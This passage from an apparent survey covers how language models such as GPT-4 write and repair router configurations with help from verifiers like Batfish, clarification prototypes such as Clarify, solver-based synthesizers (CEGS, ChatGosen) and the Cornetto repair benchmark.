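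R1 adds only one of the four communities to each route, so stanza 10 would hardly ever reject anything.

Mondal and colleagues found the error by using Batfish to search for a route with community 101:1 that the map permits. They gave the counterexample to GPT-4, which failed to fix the map. This feedback was already local, since it named one route map and one community. But it did not show why the line that seemed to handle that community had no effect. To find the cause, GPT-4 needed to know how conditions within a stanza combine, and Mondal and colleagues concluded that it did not understand this. Including an example of the difference in the standing instructions did not help either.

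The human prompt told GPT-4 to put each match statement in a separate stanza:

```
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community FROM-R3
route-map TO-R2 deny 20
 match community FROM-R4
route-map TO-R2 deny 30
 match community FROM-R5
route-map TO-R2 deny 40
 match community FROM-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 50
```

The route with 101:1 now matches stanza 10, and R1 rejects it. As with the "from bgp" conditions in the translation experiment, GPT-4 succeeded once a person told it what to change.

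### How Cisco routers combine the conditions

GPT-4's original route map may have been correct. Cisco's documentation for IOS, the operating system on many of its routers, casts doubt on whether repeated `match community` lines combine by "and".

In the general entry on route maps in the IOS 12.2 reference, Cisco states that all match commands must "pass", which seems to support Mondal and colleagues. But in the entry for `match ip address`, Cisco adds that conditions of the same kind within one stanza combine by "or", and only conditions of different kinds combine by "and". The entry for `match community`, on Cisco's *match as-path* reference page, does not cover repeated lines.

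Terry, a network operator, reported in the mailing-list post *Route-maps & multiple match conditions* that IOS merged two separate `match community` lines into one line with both lists, which then seemed to behave as "or". Another operator, Bierlair (2009), reported in *match multiple communities in route-map* that he had also expected "and" and got "or". Merging would explain how both of Cisco's statements can be true, because the stanza ends up with a single match command, which passes if any of its lists matches.

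On a router that combines the lines with "or", GPT-4's original map rejects the route with 101:1 at stanza 10, so there is no leak and Batfish's counterexample is a false alarm. Batfish must have combined the lines with "and", because in its counterexample the route gets past stanza 10.

The evidence is strong but not conclusive. Cisco's explicit statement about "or" appears in an entry about addresses, the operators' reports concern particular routers, and Mondal and colleagues do not report running the file on a router. A test on real IOS software would settle the question.

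The corrected map is safe in either case, since each of its stanzas has at most one condition, but the same discrepancy could also make a verifier accept a faulty configuration. Bierlair wanted to lengthen the AS path only for routes that matched both of two community lists. A verifier that combined the lines by "and" would accept the file, but the router would change every route that matched either list. The error would then reach the network, whereas a false alarm only leads to some extra prompts.

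### A leverage of 6

One run of the experiment took 12 automatic prompts and 2 human prompts, for a leverage (automatic prompts per human prompt) of 6. As in the translation experiment, this figure comes from a single run with very few human prompts.

The possible false alarm shows how easily the leverage can change. The "and"/"or" problem accounted for one of the two human prompts and at least one automatic prompt, the one with the counterexample. If Batfish had combined the conditions with "or", the same run would have needed one human prompt and at most 11 automatic ones, so the leverage could have been as high as 11 with no change in GPT-4's ability.

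Leverage also doesn't count the work people did before the first correction. Mondal and colleagues chose the tagging scheme, divided the policy among the routers and wrote standing instructions after seeing which mistakes GPT-4 made. When GPT-4 had to choose the strategy itself, it failed. They conclude that the user has to decide each router's role and explain it to the model. The experiment is therefore evidence that GPT-4 could turn a person's design into working configurations for a small and very regular network with the help of verifiers.

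GPT-4 also wrote every file from scratch, whereas engineers usually change configurations that are already in use. Mondal and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 could add a new policy without interfering with one that a verifier had already accepted.

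## Adding a rule to an existing policy when the request is ambiguous

Engineers often add a rule to a policy that already works. Because the router applies the first rule that matches, the new rule's position can matter as much as its content. *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a prototype for this task. GPT-4 writes the new rule without seeing the existing policy. Clarify then finds a position for the rule by asking the user how the router should treat example routes.

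Mondal and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the need for clarifying questions, because even a model that never makes mistakes lacks the information that the user left out.

### One correct stanza, three different policies

Their example is a route map named `ISP_OUT`, shown here with more descriptive list names:

```
route-map ISP_OUT deny 10
 match as-path FROM-AS32
route-map ISP_OUT deny 20
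 match ip address prefix-list BLOCKED
route-map ISP_OUT permit 30
 match local-preference 300
```

`FROM-AS32` matches routes that originated in AS 32. `BLOCKED` matches certain prefixes inside 10.0.0.0/8, 20.0.0.0/16 and 1.0.0.0/20.

The user wants to permit routes that carry the community 300:3 and whose prefix is 100.0.0.0/16 or a block inside it of up to 23 bits. The router should set their metric (the MED value) to 55. The new stanza can go at the top, at the bottom or in either of the two gaps. The table gives the results for two routes to 100.0.0.0/16, both with the community 300:3:

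| Position of the new stanza | Route from AS 32, local preference 100 | Route from another AS, local preference 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Permit, metric 55 | Permit, metric 55 |
| After stanza 10 or after stanza 20 | Deny | Permit, metric 55 |
| Bottom | Deny | Permit, metric unchanged |

The two middle positions are equivalent because no route matches both stanza 20 and the new stanza. The four positions therefore produce three different policies, all from the same correct stanza.

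A verifier cannot choose among these positions from the request alone, because the request doesn't specify which existing stanzas the new one should override. If the verifier applied the request literally to the whole route map, it would accept only the top position. But the router would then announce routes from AS 32 that stanza 10 had blocked, which might be a serious regression. If the verifier instead required every route that an existing stanza matches to be treated as before, it would accept only the bottom position.

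Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) generalize this situation in their survey of language models in network operations, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They say a request needs clarification if two different changes both pass every current check but send some traffic along different paths. They name overlapping rules with no stated priority as one of the most common causes, and they recommend that the system ask the user instead of picking a reasonable default.

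### From a request to a verified stanza

Clarify handles a request in six steps:

1. GPT-4 classifies the request as one for a route map or for an ACL. Clarify then retrieves suitable instructions and worked examples from a database.
2. GPT-4 writes a single stanza.
3. GPT-4 writes a specification for the stanza in JSON, a structured text format.
4. The user checks that the specification matches the request.
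5. Batfish checks the stanza against the specification, using `searchRoutePolicies` for route maps and `searchFilters` for ACLs. If it finds an error, GPT-4 tries again. After a set number of failures, the user starts over or provides more information.
6. Clarify compares versions of the full policy that have the stanza in different positions. It shows the user a route that they treat differently, and the user chooses the right outcome.

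In the example, the request describes only the new behavior and does not mention `ISP_OUT`. GPT-4 produced a stanza equivalent to this one:

```
ip community-list expanded TAGGED permit _300:3_
ip prefix-list BLOCK-100 permit 100.0.0.0/16 le 23

route-map NEW permit 10
 match community TAGGED
 match ip address prefix-list BLOCK-100
 set metric 55
```

The specification has four fields: the action (permit), the prefix range (written as `100.0.0.0/16:16-23`), the community (300:3) and the new metric (55).

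A complete check must confirm that the stanza permits every route that fits the description, sets each one's metric to 55, and permits no other route.

For the last step, Clarify used Batfish's `compareRoutePolicies` to compare two versions of `ISP_OUT`, one with the new stanza at the top and one with it at the bottom. Batfish found the route from AS 32 shown in the table above. Clarify then offered the user two outcomes for this route, "permit with metric 55" and "deny". If the user chooses to permit it, Clarify places the stanza at the top.

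### When one model writes both the stanza and the specification

In the 2023 experiments, the specification came from the original Cisco file or from policies that people had designed. In Clarify, GPT-4 writes both the stanza and the specification from the same request. If it misreads the request in the same way twice, the stanza matches the specification and Batfish does not detect the error.

An earlier preprint by Mondal and colleagues seems to contain an example. Its request doesn't mention a maximum prefix length, yet the stanza and the specification both limit it to 23 bits. The published version adds the limit to the request, so the preprint may have just left it out. But if GPT-4 had invented the limit, Batfish would still have accepted the stanza, and only the user could have noticed the problem.

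Research on other kinds of software suggests that shared errors are common. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the language model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for one small programming task. Eight contained the same error and only five were correct, so a vote would have selected the wrong specification.

One method has the model write the specification in two specially constructed languages and accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The languages differ so much in structure that the model cannot translate one version into the other piece by piece. Compared with the best alternative, the method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and by 42.9% on another.

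Clarify also compares two formal versions of a request, but they have nearly the same structure. The stanza and the JSON specification each list a prefix range, a community and a metric. Dai and colleagues argue that if two languages differ only in vocabulary, comparing them is no better than voting within one language. On that view, agreement between GPT-4's stanza and its specification rules out mistakes made in only one of them, but is weak evidence that GPT-4 understood the request.

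GPT-4 does at least write the specification from the request and not from the finished stanza. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what can happen when a model also sees the code. They gave three models, including GPT-5.5, the requirements and code for 1,403 C programs, 903 of which were faulty. Some faulty programs passed verification because the model's specification was too weak to expose the error or described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem.

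Only the user's check therefore tests whether the specification matches what the user intended. Mondal and colleagues consider this check easy for a single stanza, which is plausible given that the specification has four short fields. It is certainly easier than reviewing a whole configuration. But the user has to know that "16-23" is a range of prefix lengths, and has to notice missing conditions as well as wrong ones. Mondal and colleagues did not measure how often users approve a faulty specification.

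*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar review. Its system, Xumi, translates a request into a structured description of ACL rules, which an operator approves or corrects. Without corrections, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 98.5% of requests right for a simulated campus network and 90% for a simulated cloud network. With at most two rounds of corrections, it got all of them right. The model could therefore use the operators' feedback, but the rounds continued until every description was correct, so the experiment does not measure how often a reviewer would miss an error.

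Simple programs can catch some mistakes before the user looks. In Masood and Nofal (2026), *Can You Check That?*, a 49-line program checks JSON specifications that small language models wrote from English network requirements. Every location and prefix in the specification must appear in the request, and the number of rules must roughly match the number of requirements. Still, 5.6% of the specifications that the system accepted after this check were wrong. A similar rule for numbers would have flagged the 23 in the preprint's example, because that number was not in the request. But no such rule can detect that a model has swapped "permit" and "deny".

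The request itself may also be unclear, as when it mentions "the port serving our core switch uplink" without identifying the port. Xumi treats any field the operator omits as "any" and relies on the review to catch mistakes. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, tried to detect such gaps from the model's own uncertainty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to write commands for one type of Juniper switch and ran it up to 30 times on each of 198 requests. Answers were more likely to be wrong when they varied widely between runs. The model tended to be uncertain about the values in its commands when a request left out values, and about the keywords when the task description was vague.

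This method could help Clarify decide when to ask about the request itself. It would not show where a stanza belongs in the existing policy, because GPT-4 is not given that policy and can generate a stanza with complete confidence even when it could go in several positions.

### Which updates a single new rule can make

Mondal and colleagues describe the placement problem formally. Let S* be the new rule. For an input r (a route or a packet), let M(r) be the rule that decides it now and M′(r) the rule that the user wants to decide it after the update. Inserting S* somewhere in the list can produce M′ only under three conditions:

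1. For every r, M′(r) is either M(r) or S*. The update doesn't transfer an input from one old rule to another.
2. If M′(r) = S*, then r matches S*.
3. Suppose that r and r′ both match S*, and that the user wants r to stay with its old rule and r′ to go to S*. Then M(r) must come before M(r′) in the list.

The third condition guarantees that a suitable position exists. S* has to come after M(r), or it would match r first, and before M(r′), or it would never receive r′.

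The third condition in the paper's formula, M(r) ≤ M(r′), also allows the two rules to be the same. This appears to be a mistake, since S* cannot be both before and after one rule. For example, stanza 10 of `ISP_OUT` rejects both 100.0.0.0/16 and 100.0.0.0/17 when they come from AS 32, so no position for the new stanza would permit only one of them. The condition should therefore be M(r) < M(r′), as the paper's explanation implies.

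### Finding the position with few questions

Clarify's algorithm first collects the existing rules that overlap with S*, meaning that at least one input matches both. Moving S* past any other rule has no effect. If k rules overlap, there are k + 1 positions to distinguish: before all of them, between two neighbors, or after all of them. (The unwritten denial at the end does not count here, because a rule placed after it would never apply.)

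The algorithm then takes the middle overlapping rule and shows the user an input that this rule currently decides and S* also matches. If the user wants S* to decide that input, S* must go before the middle rule; otherwise, it must go after. Either answer eliminates about half of the positions, and the algorithm repeats the step with the rest.

Each question has two possible answers, so q questions can distinguish at most 2^q positions. The search therefore needs 2^q ≥ k + 1, and the number of questions in the worst case is

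q = ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For k = 7 there are 8 positions, and log₂ 8 = 3. If position 0 is before all seven rules and position i is directly after rule i, a search could go like this:

1. Clarify asks about rule 4. The user wants the new rule to decide the example, so positions 0 to 3 remain.
2. Clarify asks about rule 2. The user wants to keep the old behavior, so positions 2 and 3 remain.
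3. Clarify asks about rule 3. The user wants the new rule to decide, so S* goes in position 2, between rules 2 and 3.

Even 100 overlapping rules would require only 7 questions.

Some overlaps don't require asking the user a question. Ding and colleagues found that many apparent conflicts between ACL rules disappear once you consider the rules above them. Suppose an ACL first denies all traffic from data center 2 to data center 3, and then permits web traffic from anywhere to data center 3. A new rule that denies everything from data center 2 seems to conflict with the second rule, but the first rule already denies all the traffic that the new rule and the second rule both match.

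To exclude such cases, Ding and colleagues calculate which traffic actually reaches each rule. If Rⱼ is the set of packets that meet the conditions of rule j, the rule decides only the set

Tⱼ = Rⱼ − (T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tⱼ₋₁)

The position of a new rule relative to rule j matters only if the new rule matches some packets in Tⱼ and treats them differently from rule j. If Clarify counted only the existing rules that meet this condition, it would reduce k and avoid searching for examples that do not exist.

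Asking the user questions can also narrow down candidates outside networking. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that drafts configurations for cloud services. Standard validation tools for these configurations catch syntax and type errors, but not a mismatch with what the user wanted. After each answer, the system discards the candidate configurations that don't fit it.

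### Wishes that no single position can satisfy

Binary search is fast because the user doesn't have to answer a question about every overlap. With seven overlapping rules, the user answers three questions and the algorithm infers the answers for the other four rules, which is valid only if the user's wishes meet the third condition.

There may be no position for the new stanza that does everything the user wants. Suppose that the user of `ISP_OUT` wants to permit the tagged routes from AS 32 but also wants routes with local preference 300 from other networks to keep their existing metric. The new stanza would have to go before stanza 10 and after stanza 30, which is impossible. If Clarify first shows the user an example for stanza 10, the user chooses "permit", and only the top position remains. The search ends without an example for stanza 30, and the new stanza changes the metric of routes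 that the user wanted to leave alone. Clarify could prevent this by showing an example for each of the k overlaps before it installs the stanza, but the user would then have to look at all of them.

Xumi avoids the problem differently, although only for ACLs, by always putting new rules at the top. It first shows the operator all the existing behavior that the new rules would change, and the operator describes in English what to protect. Xumi then adds rules above the new ones to preserve the old treatment of the protected traffic. The operator can protect any part of the affected traffic, including combinations that no single insertion could produce. One broad instruction, such as protecting all web traffic, can cover many conflicts. The disadvantages are a longer ACL and a potentially long list of conflicts to review.

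The Clarify prototype is more limited than its algorithm because it only compares the top and bottom positions. A reasonable policy for `ISP_OUT` is to keep blocking routes from AS 32 but set the metric of all other tagged routes to 55, which requires a middle position. A user who wants this policy will get a wrong one even by answering the prototype's question truthfully. If the prototype shows the route from AS 32, the user will choose "deny", and the prototype will put the stanza at the bottom, where routes with local preference 300 keep their old metric. If it shows a route from another network with local preference 300, the user will choose "metric 55". The prototype will then put the stanza at the top, and the router will start to announce routes from AS 32.

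### How often rules overlap

The position of a new rule matters only if it overlaps with existing rules, so Mondal and colleagues extended Batfish to count overlaps in the configurations of a large cloud provider and a university campus. For ACLs, they counted pairs of rules that match a common packet and treat it differently. For route maps, they counted all pairs of stanzas that match a common route, regardless of their actions.

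| Network and type of policy | Policies examined | Policies with overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, ACLs | 237 | 69 (29%) |
| Cloud, route policies | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |
| Campus, ACLs | 11,088 | 37.7% |
| Campus, ACLs, without trivial cases | 11,088 | About 18.6% |
| Campus, route maps | 169 | 2 (1.2%) |

ACLs with overlapping rules often had many overlaps. Of the 69 cloud ACLs, 48 had more than 20 overlaps, and one that filtered traffic from outside had over 100. Of the campus ACLs with conflicts, 27% had more than 20. Heavy overlap was much less common in the cloud's route policies, only three of which had more than 20 overlapping pairs.

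The "trivial cases" are pairs in which one rule covers everything that the other matches, such as a permission for one pair of hosts and a final rule that denies all traffic. Usually only one order makes sense, because the narrower rule would never apply if it came second. But a user who adds a broad denial might not want to keep the narrow exceptions already in the list. The share of campus ACLs with a real potential for ambiguity is therefore probably between 18.6% and 37.7%.

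These figures are only a rough guide to how often a new rule would be ambiguous, because they describe overlaps among existing rules, not overlaps between those rules and a new one. The route-map counts are upper bounds, since they include overlapping stanzas with the same action. The ACL counts may include conflicts that earlier rules hide. However, the cloud routers often applied several route maps in sequence, and overlaps between different maps can also matter. The cloud sample left out configurations from router makers whose formats Batfish could not parse.

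Even so, the measurements support the case for asking, especially for ACLs. In the campus network, route maps hardly overlapped, so an engineer could have placed most new stanzas almost anywhere.

### A test on three routers

Mondal and colleagues tested Clarify by building the configurations of three routers, M, R1 and R2, one stanza at a time. The synthetic network, based on an example from Lightyear, connected a data center, a management network and two Internet providers. The policies included no transit between the providers, a preferred path to one service in the data center, and a ban on announcing prefixes that should never appear on the public Internet. As in the 2023 experiment, the researchers divided these global policies into local ones for each router.

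| Router | Route maps | Model calls | User clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| R1 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| R2 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 33 | 17 |

GPT-4 wrote every stanza correctly on the first attempt, a clear improvement on its 2023 drafts. Writing one stanza at a time is easier than writing a whole file, and Clarify gave GPT-4 examples of similar requests. But Mondal and colleagues did not compare Clarify with GPT-4 on its own, so the test does not show how much each change contributed.

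It also gives little evidence of Batfish's value in correcting drafts, since there was nothing to correct. Leverage by the 2023 measure was zero, because there were no automatic correction prompts and 17 human answers. The user's work had shifted from fixing the model's mistakes to explaining what they wanted. The 17 answers don't include the user's checks of the JSON specifications, which also take time.

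Mondal and colleagues call their work a toy demonstration and say that it needs much more testing with real operators. Each route map in the test had only a few stanzas, whereas they found ACLs in the cloud with dozens of overlaps. Clarify cannot delete or change existing rules, or add entries to prefix lists, community lists or AS-path lists, where conflicts can also arise.

Adding several rules in sequence can fail even if a correct order exists. Suppose an ACL contains rule A, which permits all traffic from 10.1.0.0/24. The user first adds rule X, which permits all traffic from 10.2.0.0/24. A and X do not overlap, so their order makes no difference, and Clarify might put X after A. The user then adds rule Y, which denies web traffic from 10.0.0.0/8, and wants it to override A but not X. Y must therefore come before A and after X, which is impossible because A already comes before X. If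 Clarify had put X before A, Y could have gone between them. Mondal and colleagues note that the algorithm still works if all the new rules belong next to each other. In other cases, a system would have to move rules it had already placed, which Clarify cannot do.

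## Combining a language model with a conventional configuration synthesizer

In the experiments so far, GPT-4 had to both interpret a request and write every value in the file. It got some values wrong, changing an OSPF link cost in the Juniper translation and giving routers wrong addresses in the star network. Other researchers use a language model to interpret the request and a conventional program, called a configuration synthesizer, to compute the values that must be exact.

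Configuration synthesizers predate these experiments. A verifier checks a finished configuration against a specification φ, whereas a synthesizer takes φ and a template C(x) with blanks x, then looks for values of x that make M(C(x), e), the forwarding predicted in environment e, satisfy φ. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *ChatGosen* that the synthesizer NetComplete computes OSPF and BGP settings with an SMT solver. Such a solver finds values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or determines that none exist.

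Engineers who use a synthesizer have to write the template and express the specification in the tool's own language. Researchers have tried using language models for both tasks.

### From English requirements to a specification

In *NetConfEval*, Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2024) tested how well the models of that time could write specifications. They generated 3,200 requirements for a network of 33 routers and converted them into English with fixed templates. The requirements covered reachability, waypoints (routers that traffic must pass through) and load balancing over several paths. The models had to turn the sentences back into structured data. For instance, a requirement that traffic from switch s1 to host h1 go through s2 becomes an entry under "waypoint" that links the pair (s1, h1) to s2.

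OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo translated 20 reachability requirements in a single prompt with 100% accuracy. This cost about a tenth as much as translating them one by one, because each prompt repeats the same instructions. Accuracy fell as the batches grew, especially for weaker models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models ran into their length limits, because most answers broke off when a batch approached 100 requirements. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo after extra training on similar examples.

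These sentences were much more regular than what operators write, so the test measured transcription more than understanding.

Requirements can also contradict each other. Wang and colleagues inserted direct contradictions, such as "h1 cannot reach h2" next to "h1 can reach h2", and GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo found almost all of them. The models did better when they looked for conflicts as a separate task than when they looked while translating. They also raised some false alarms, for example when one requirement sent traffic through Basel and another spread it over three paths.

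GPT-4 usually missed less direct conflicts. Suppose that traffic from s1 to h2 must pass through s2, but s2 must not be able to reach h2. No network can satisfy both requirements, yet GPT-4 mostly translated them without comment. Dividing a long list into small batches makes such conflicts even harder to detect, because the two requirements may end up in different prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the complete specification to an SMT solver, which can determine that no solution exists.

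Their other tests support leaving calculation to a program. GPT-4-Turbo could not reliably work out shortest paths in a network of 10 devices, so Wang and colleagues asked it to write Python code to compute them. When given detailed instructions, the model always produced code that passed their test cases, with few or no retries. Models have become much better at calculation since 2024, but a program still has an advantage because engineers can test it once and reuse it on other networks.

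Wang and colleagues also built a prototype that connects GPT-4-Turbo to SyNET, a synthesizer whose specifications use a logic-based query language. They gave the model the SyNET paper and requirements in English. One requirement was that traffic of the class R2_N1 go from R1 to R3 and then to R2, using only OSPF. GPT-4-Turbo correctly wrote:

```
Fwd(R2_N1, R1, R3, ospf)
Fwd(R2_N1, R3, R2, ospf)
```

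Some of GPT-4-Turbo's other constraints differed from the expected ones because the SyNET software did not match the paper. The test was also easier than real use, because GPT-4-Turbo had written the English requirements from SyNET's examples and was translating its own sentences back into the original format.

### CEGS and examples from the manual

Documentation helps a model only if the model receives the right part. In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write short configurations for small networks, five times each. With the full manual in the prompt, one run produced a file that loaded without errors for a simple OSPF network, and three did for a more complex one. When the model chose a section from the table of contents and read only that, it succeeded in every network. When an automatic search selected the passages, all five runs on the simple OSPF network failed because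 the search retrieved the wrong ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CEGS*, a different group from the one behind ChatGosen, built a synthesizer around this problem. Manuals contain worked examples, but an example with a handful of routers does not directly fit a network with hundreds. CEGS finds a suitable example and adapts it using graph neural networks. These are models that represent each router as a list of numbers and repeatedly combine it with the lists of its neighbors, so that routers in similar positions end up with similar numbers. CEGS works in four steps:

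1. A graph neural network called the Querier looks through the device documentation for an example that fits the request.
2. Another one, the Classifier, determines which role from the example each router in the target network should play.
3. A language model translates the request into the solver's language and writes configuration templates that follow the example. The templates then go through checks and corrections.
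4. NetComplete computes the missing values and fills them in.

Suppose the manual's example has two border routers and prefers the provider connected to one of them. The Classifier has to match each router in the target network to the preferred border router, the backup, or neither. The language model can then write the same kind of import policy for all routers with the same role. NetComplete sets the local preferences so that traffic takes the intended exit.

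CEGS produced correct configurations for a network of 1,094 devices without human help. The most advanced earlier synthesizer based on a language model was more than 30 times slower on average, even with help from human experts. For comparison, the star network that Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) used to test the ideas behind CoSynth had six routers.

The 1,094-device result is the stronger evidence that the division of labor works at a realistic scale. The speed comparison is between complete systems, so the ratio alone does not show how much of the gain comes from the examples and how much from the solver. Still, a solver chooses all the values together, which avoids repeated rounds of correction. "Correct" here means that the configurations meet the stated requirements.

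### ChatGosen and the calculation of link costs

According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of ChatGosen, CEGS still depends on the language and assumptions of an existing synthesizer. ChatGosen has its own solver module and a simple format that connects it to the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model divides the request into subtasks of the form

(device, operation, neighboring device, value)

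and writes a question mark if the value needs to be calculated. In one example, the operator wants traffic for 192.1.12.0/24 to follow the path A-B-C-E. GPT-4o's subtasks send traffic for another prefix, 192.1.13.0/24, through K and F instead:

| Subtask | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (A, set-static, B, 192.1.12.0/24) | A sends traffic for the first prefix to B |
| (A, set-static, K, 192.1.13.0/24) | A sends traffic for the second prefix to K |
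| (B, set-cost, C, ?) and (C, set-cost, E, ?) | OSPF costs on the path through C |
| (K, set-cost, F, ?) and (F, set-cost, E, ?) | OSPF costs on the path through F |

A needs the static routes because an OSPF link cost is the same for every destination. If both prefixes lie beyond E, OSPF alone would send their traffic along the same lowest-cost path, or split it between two paths if their costs tied.

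The solver module then calculates the costs. Let W(P) be the sum of the link costs on path P. If traffic should prefer path P₁, then P₂, then P₃, the module solves

minimize W(P₁), subject to W(P₁) < W(P₂) < W(P₃)

where all costs are whole numbers that OSPF allows. For a choice between B-C-E and B-D-E, the solution in the paper sets the costs of B-C and C-E to 1 and those of B-D and D-E to 2. The totals are 2 and 4, so B uses the path through C. If all four costs were 1, the paths would tie and B would spread the traffic over both. When there are three paths, the order of P₂ and P₃ matters only if P₁ fails.

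GPT-4o then turns each completed subtask into router commands. For a familiar operation, ChatGosen supplies a stored example, such as the command for a cost of 110, and GPT-4o adapts it. For a new operation, GPT-4o works from the router maker's manual and adds its result to the stored examples. A conventional program checks the syntax and returns errors to the model, but nothing checks how the commands behave. GPT-4o could therefore produce a valid command that does the wrong thing, and unless someone reviews the new example, ChatGosen might use it in later configurations.

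### How accurate ChatGosen was

Liu and colleagues tested ChatGosen on ten real network layouts with 16 to 64 routers and on ten types of request, and ran the finished configurations in a network simulator. They compared ChatGosen with GPT-4o writing the files directly, and with a version in which GPT-4o could call the solver's functions but did not first divide the request into subtasks. The table gives forwarding accuracy, the share of the intended forwarding path that also appears in the actual one.

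| Routers | Requests at once | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver functions | ChatGosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 23% | 87% | 100% |
| 32 | 2 | 14% | 72% | 95% |
| 64 | 3 | 11% | 46% | 89% |

In the smallest test, access to the solver added 64 percentage points and dividing the task into subtasks added 13. In the largest, the solver added 35 points and the subtasks 43. A solver is of limited use if the model calls the wrong function or omits a necessary one.

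The number of routers and the number of requests rise together in this table, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. But with a single request, GPT-4o's subtasks were complete and correct at every network size, and the forwarding was fully correct even with 64 routers. The number of requests therefore seems to be the main difficulty. It also affected the running time more, since going from one request to three made synthesis three to four times slower, while going from 16 routers to 64 at most doubled the time. The slowest case took 7 minutes and 47 seconds.

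The accuracy measure can give partial credit for a request that ChatGosen did not fulfill, so an accuracy of 89% does not mean that it fulfilled 89% of the requests. For example, if the measure counts links and the intended path is A-B-C-E, a configuration that makes C drop the packets still scores 67%, because two of the three links match. The formula also cannot score a request to stop unwanted traffic, because the intended path is then empty and the denominator is zero. One of the ten request types was to block transit, so the formula needs an addition for that type, which Liu and colleagues do not describe.

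The baseline is also dated. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models would probably do much better than 11% to 23% without a solver.

### Errors that remain after the split

Most of ChatGosen's failures came from errors in the subtasks. When given several requests at once, GPT-4o left out necessary subtasks, added unnecessary ones, or linked a value to the wrong device, interface or prefix. In 2024, Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-4-Turbo made a similar omission, sometimes merging two requirements into one function call and losing one of them.

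The split therefore removes calculation errors but only some errors in choosing interfaces and addresses. The subtask (B, set-cost, C, 1) identifies the neighbor but not the interface on B that leads to it. If GPT-4o picks the wrong interface, it assigns the correct cost to the wrong link. Likewise, the subtask for A's static route contains the destination prefix but not B's address, which the final command needs. A program that looked up interfaces and addresses in the topology could prevent both mistakes.

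Separate requests can also conflict through the values chosen for them. Liu and colleagues describe their solver module as keeping values consistent within one request. But OSPF costs affect all traffic on a link, so costs that are right for one request could divert the traffic of another. To rule this out, the solver has to handle the constraints of all requests together.

A misread request is harder to detect than a wrong number. If the model swaps the two prefixes in the example above, the solver computes valid costs for a network that sends each kind of traffic along the other's path. A verifier that uses the same specification will accept the result, as with Clarify, the prototype by Mondal and colleagues. The solver also cannot resolve an ambiguous request.

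The solver also limits what an operator can ask for. *ConfigReco*, a 2023 paper on recommending configurations that predates CEGS, notes that engineers must configure by hand any protocol that a synthesizer does not cover. To add a protocol to ChatGosen, experts have to supply new examples, define the new operations and write a new solver module. Wang and colleagues tried a more flexible approach in a prototype for programmable switches. When an operator wanted traffic to avoid two switches, which the specification format could not express, they added a new type of requirement and had GPT-4-Turbo extend the path-finding program it had written. The extension was quick, but test cases give weaker assurance than a solver's constraints.

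ChatGosen always generates a network's configurations from the complete list of requests. In a running network, a new request may conflict with the existing configuration or require the solver to recompute values. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Even when synthesized files are correct, they can look very different from handwritten ones. According to *ConfigReco*, operators find synthesized files hard to understand and rarely deploy them.

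## Repairing misconfigured networks in a single attempt

In most of the earlier experiments, a verifier helped the model correct its drafts, so the finished configurations are poor evidence of how often the model was right without help. Cornetto, a benchmark that Protogeros and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in April 2026, measures this directly. The model receives the files of a misconfigured network and proposes a repair. Batfish simulates the repaired network and a program scores the result, but the model never sees the score and cannot try again.

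The benchmark grew out of *Continual Benchmarking of LLM-Based Systems on Networking Operations* (2025), a conference poster by Protogeros and Vanbever. They tested three older models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on just over 100 cases.

### Building a scenario

Each scenario starts with a working network. Its layout comes from the Topology Zoo, a collection of real network layouts, and a program generates the configurations. Protogeros and colleagues could not use a synthesizer such as NetComplete, because synthesizers tend to produce simple, uniform files that may lack the features the faults disrupt. For example, one fault disrupts route reflection, in which a central router passes BGP routes to the others in its network. Route reflection requires BGP sessions inside the network, and those sessions require a protocol such as OSPF so that the routers can reach each other.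 The generator therefore starts with the chosen faults and adds every feature that they depend on. It then divides the routers into autonomous systems, assigns addresses and writes the files.

This method builds on *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021), which generated configurations to test the verifiers themselves. It found new bugs in the router models of every verifier it tested. Cornetto's scores depend on how accurately Batfish models the routers.

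The generator then injects one to eight faults from a library of 27 types, 11 of which involve BGP. According to *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), the library is based on past incidents, Internet standards and troubleshooting manuals. The table gives examples from each part of the library. (IS-IS is another protocol that finds shortest paths inside a network.)

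| Area | Injected fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BGP | Wrong AS number for a neighbor | The two routers exchange no routes |
| BGP | Import and export route maps swapped | Each filter applies to routes in the wrong direction |
| OSPF | Extremely high cost on one link | Traffic takes a different path |
| IS-IS | Router in the wrong area | The router loses its connections to nearby routers |
| Addressing | Different prefix lengths at the two ends of a link | The routing protocol does not use the link |
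| Static routes | Missing route behind an announced prefix | The router stops announcing the prefix |
| Routing policy | Stanza changed from permit to deny | Neighbors lose routes they used to receive |
| Redistribution | BGP routes no longer passed into OSPF | Routers inside the network cannot reach outside prefixes |
| ACLs | Denial of all traffic added at the top | The interface drops everything |

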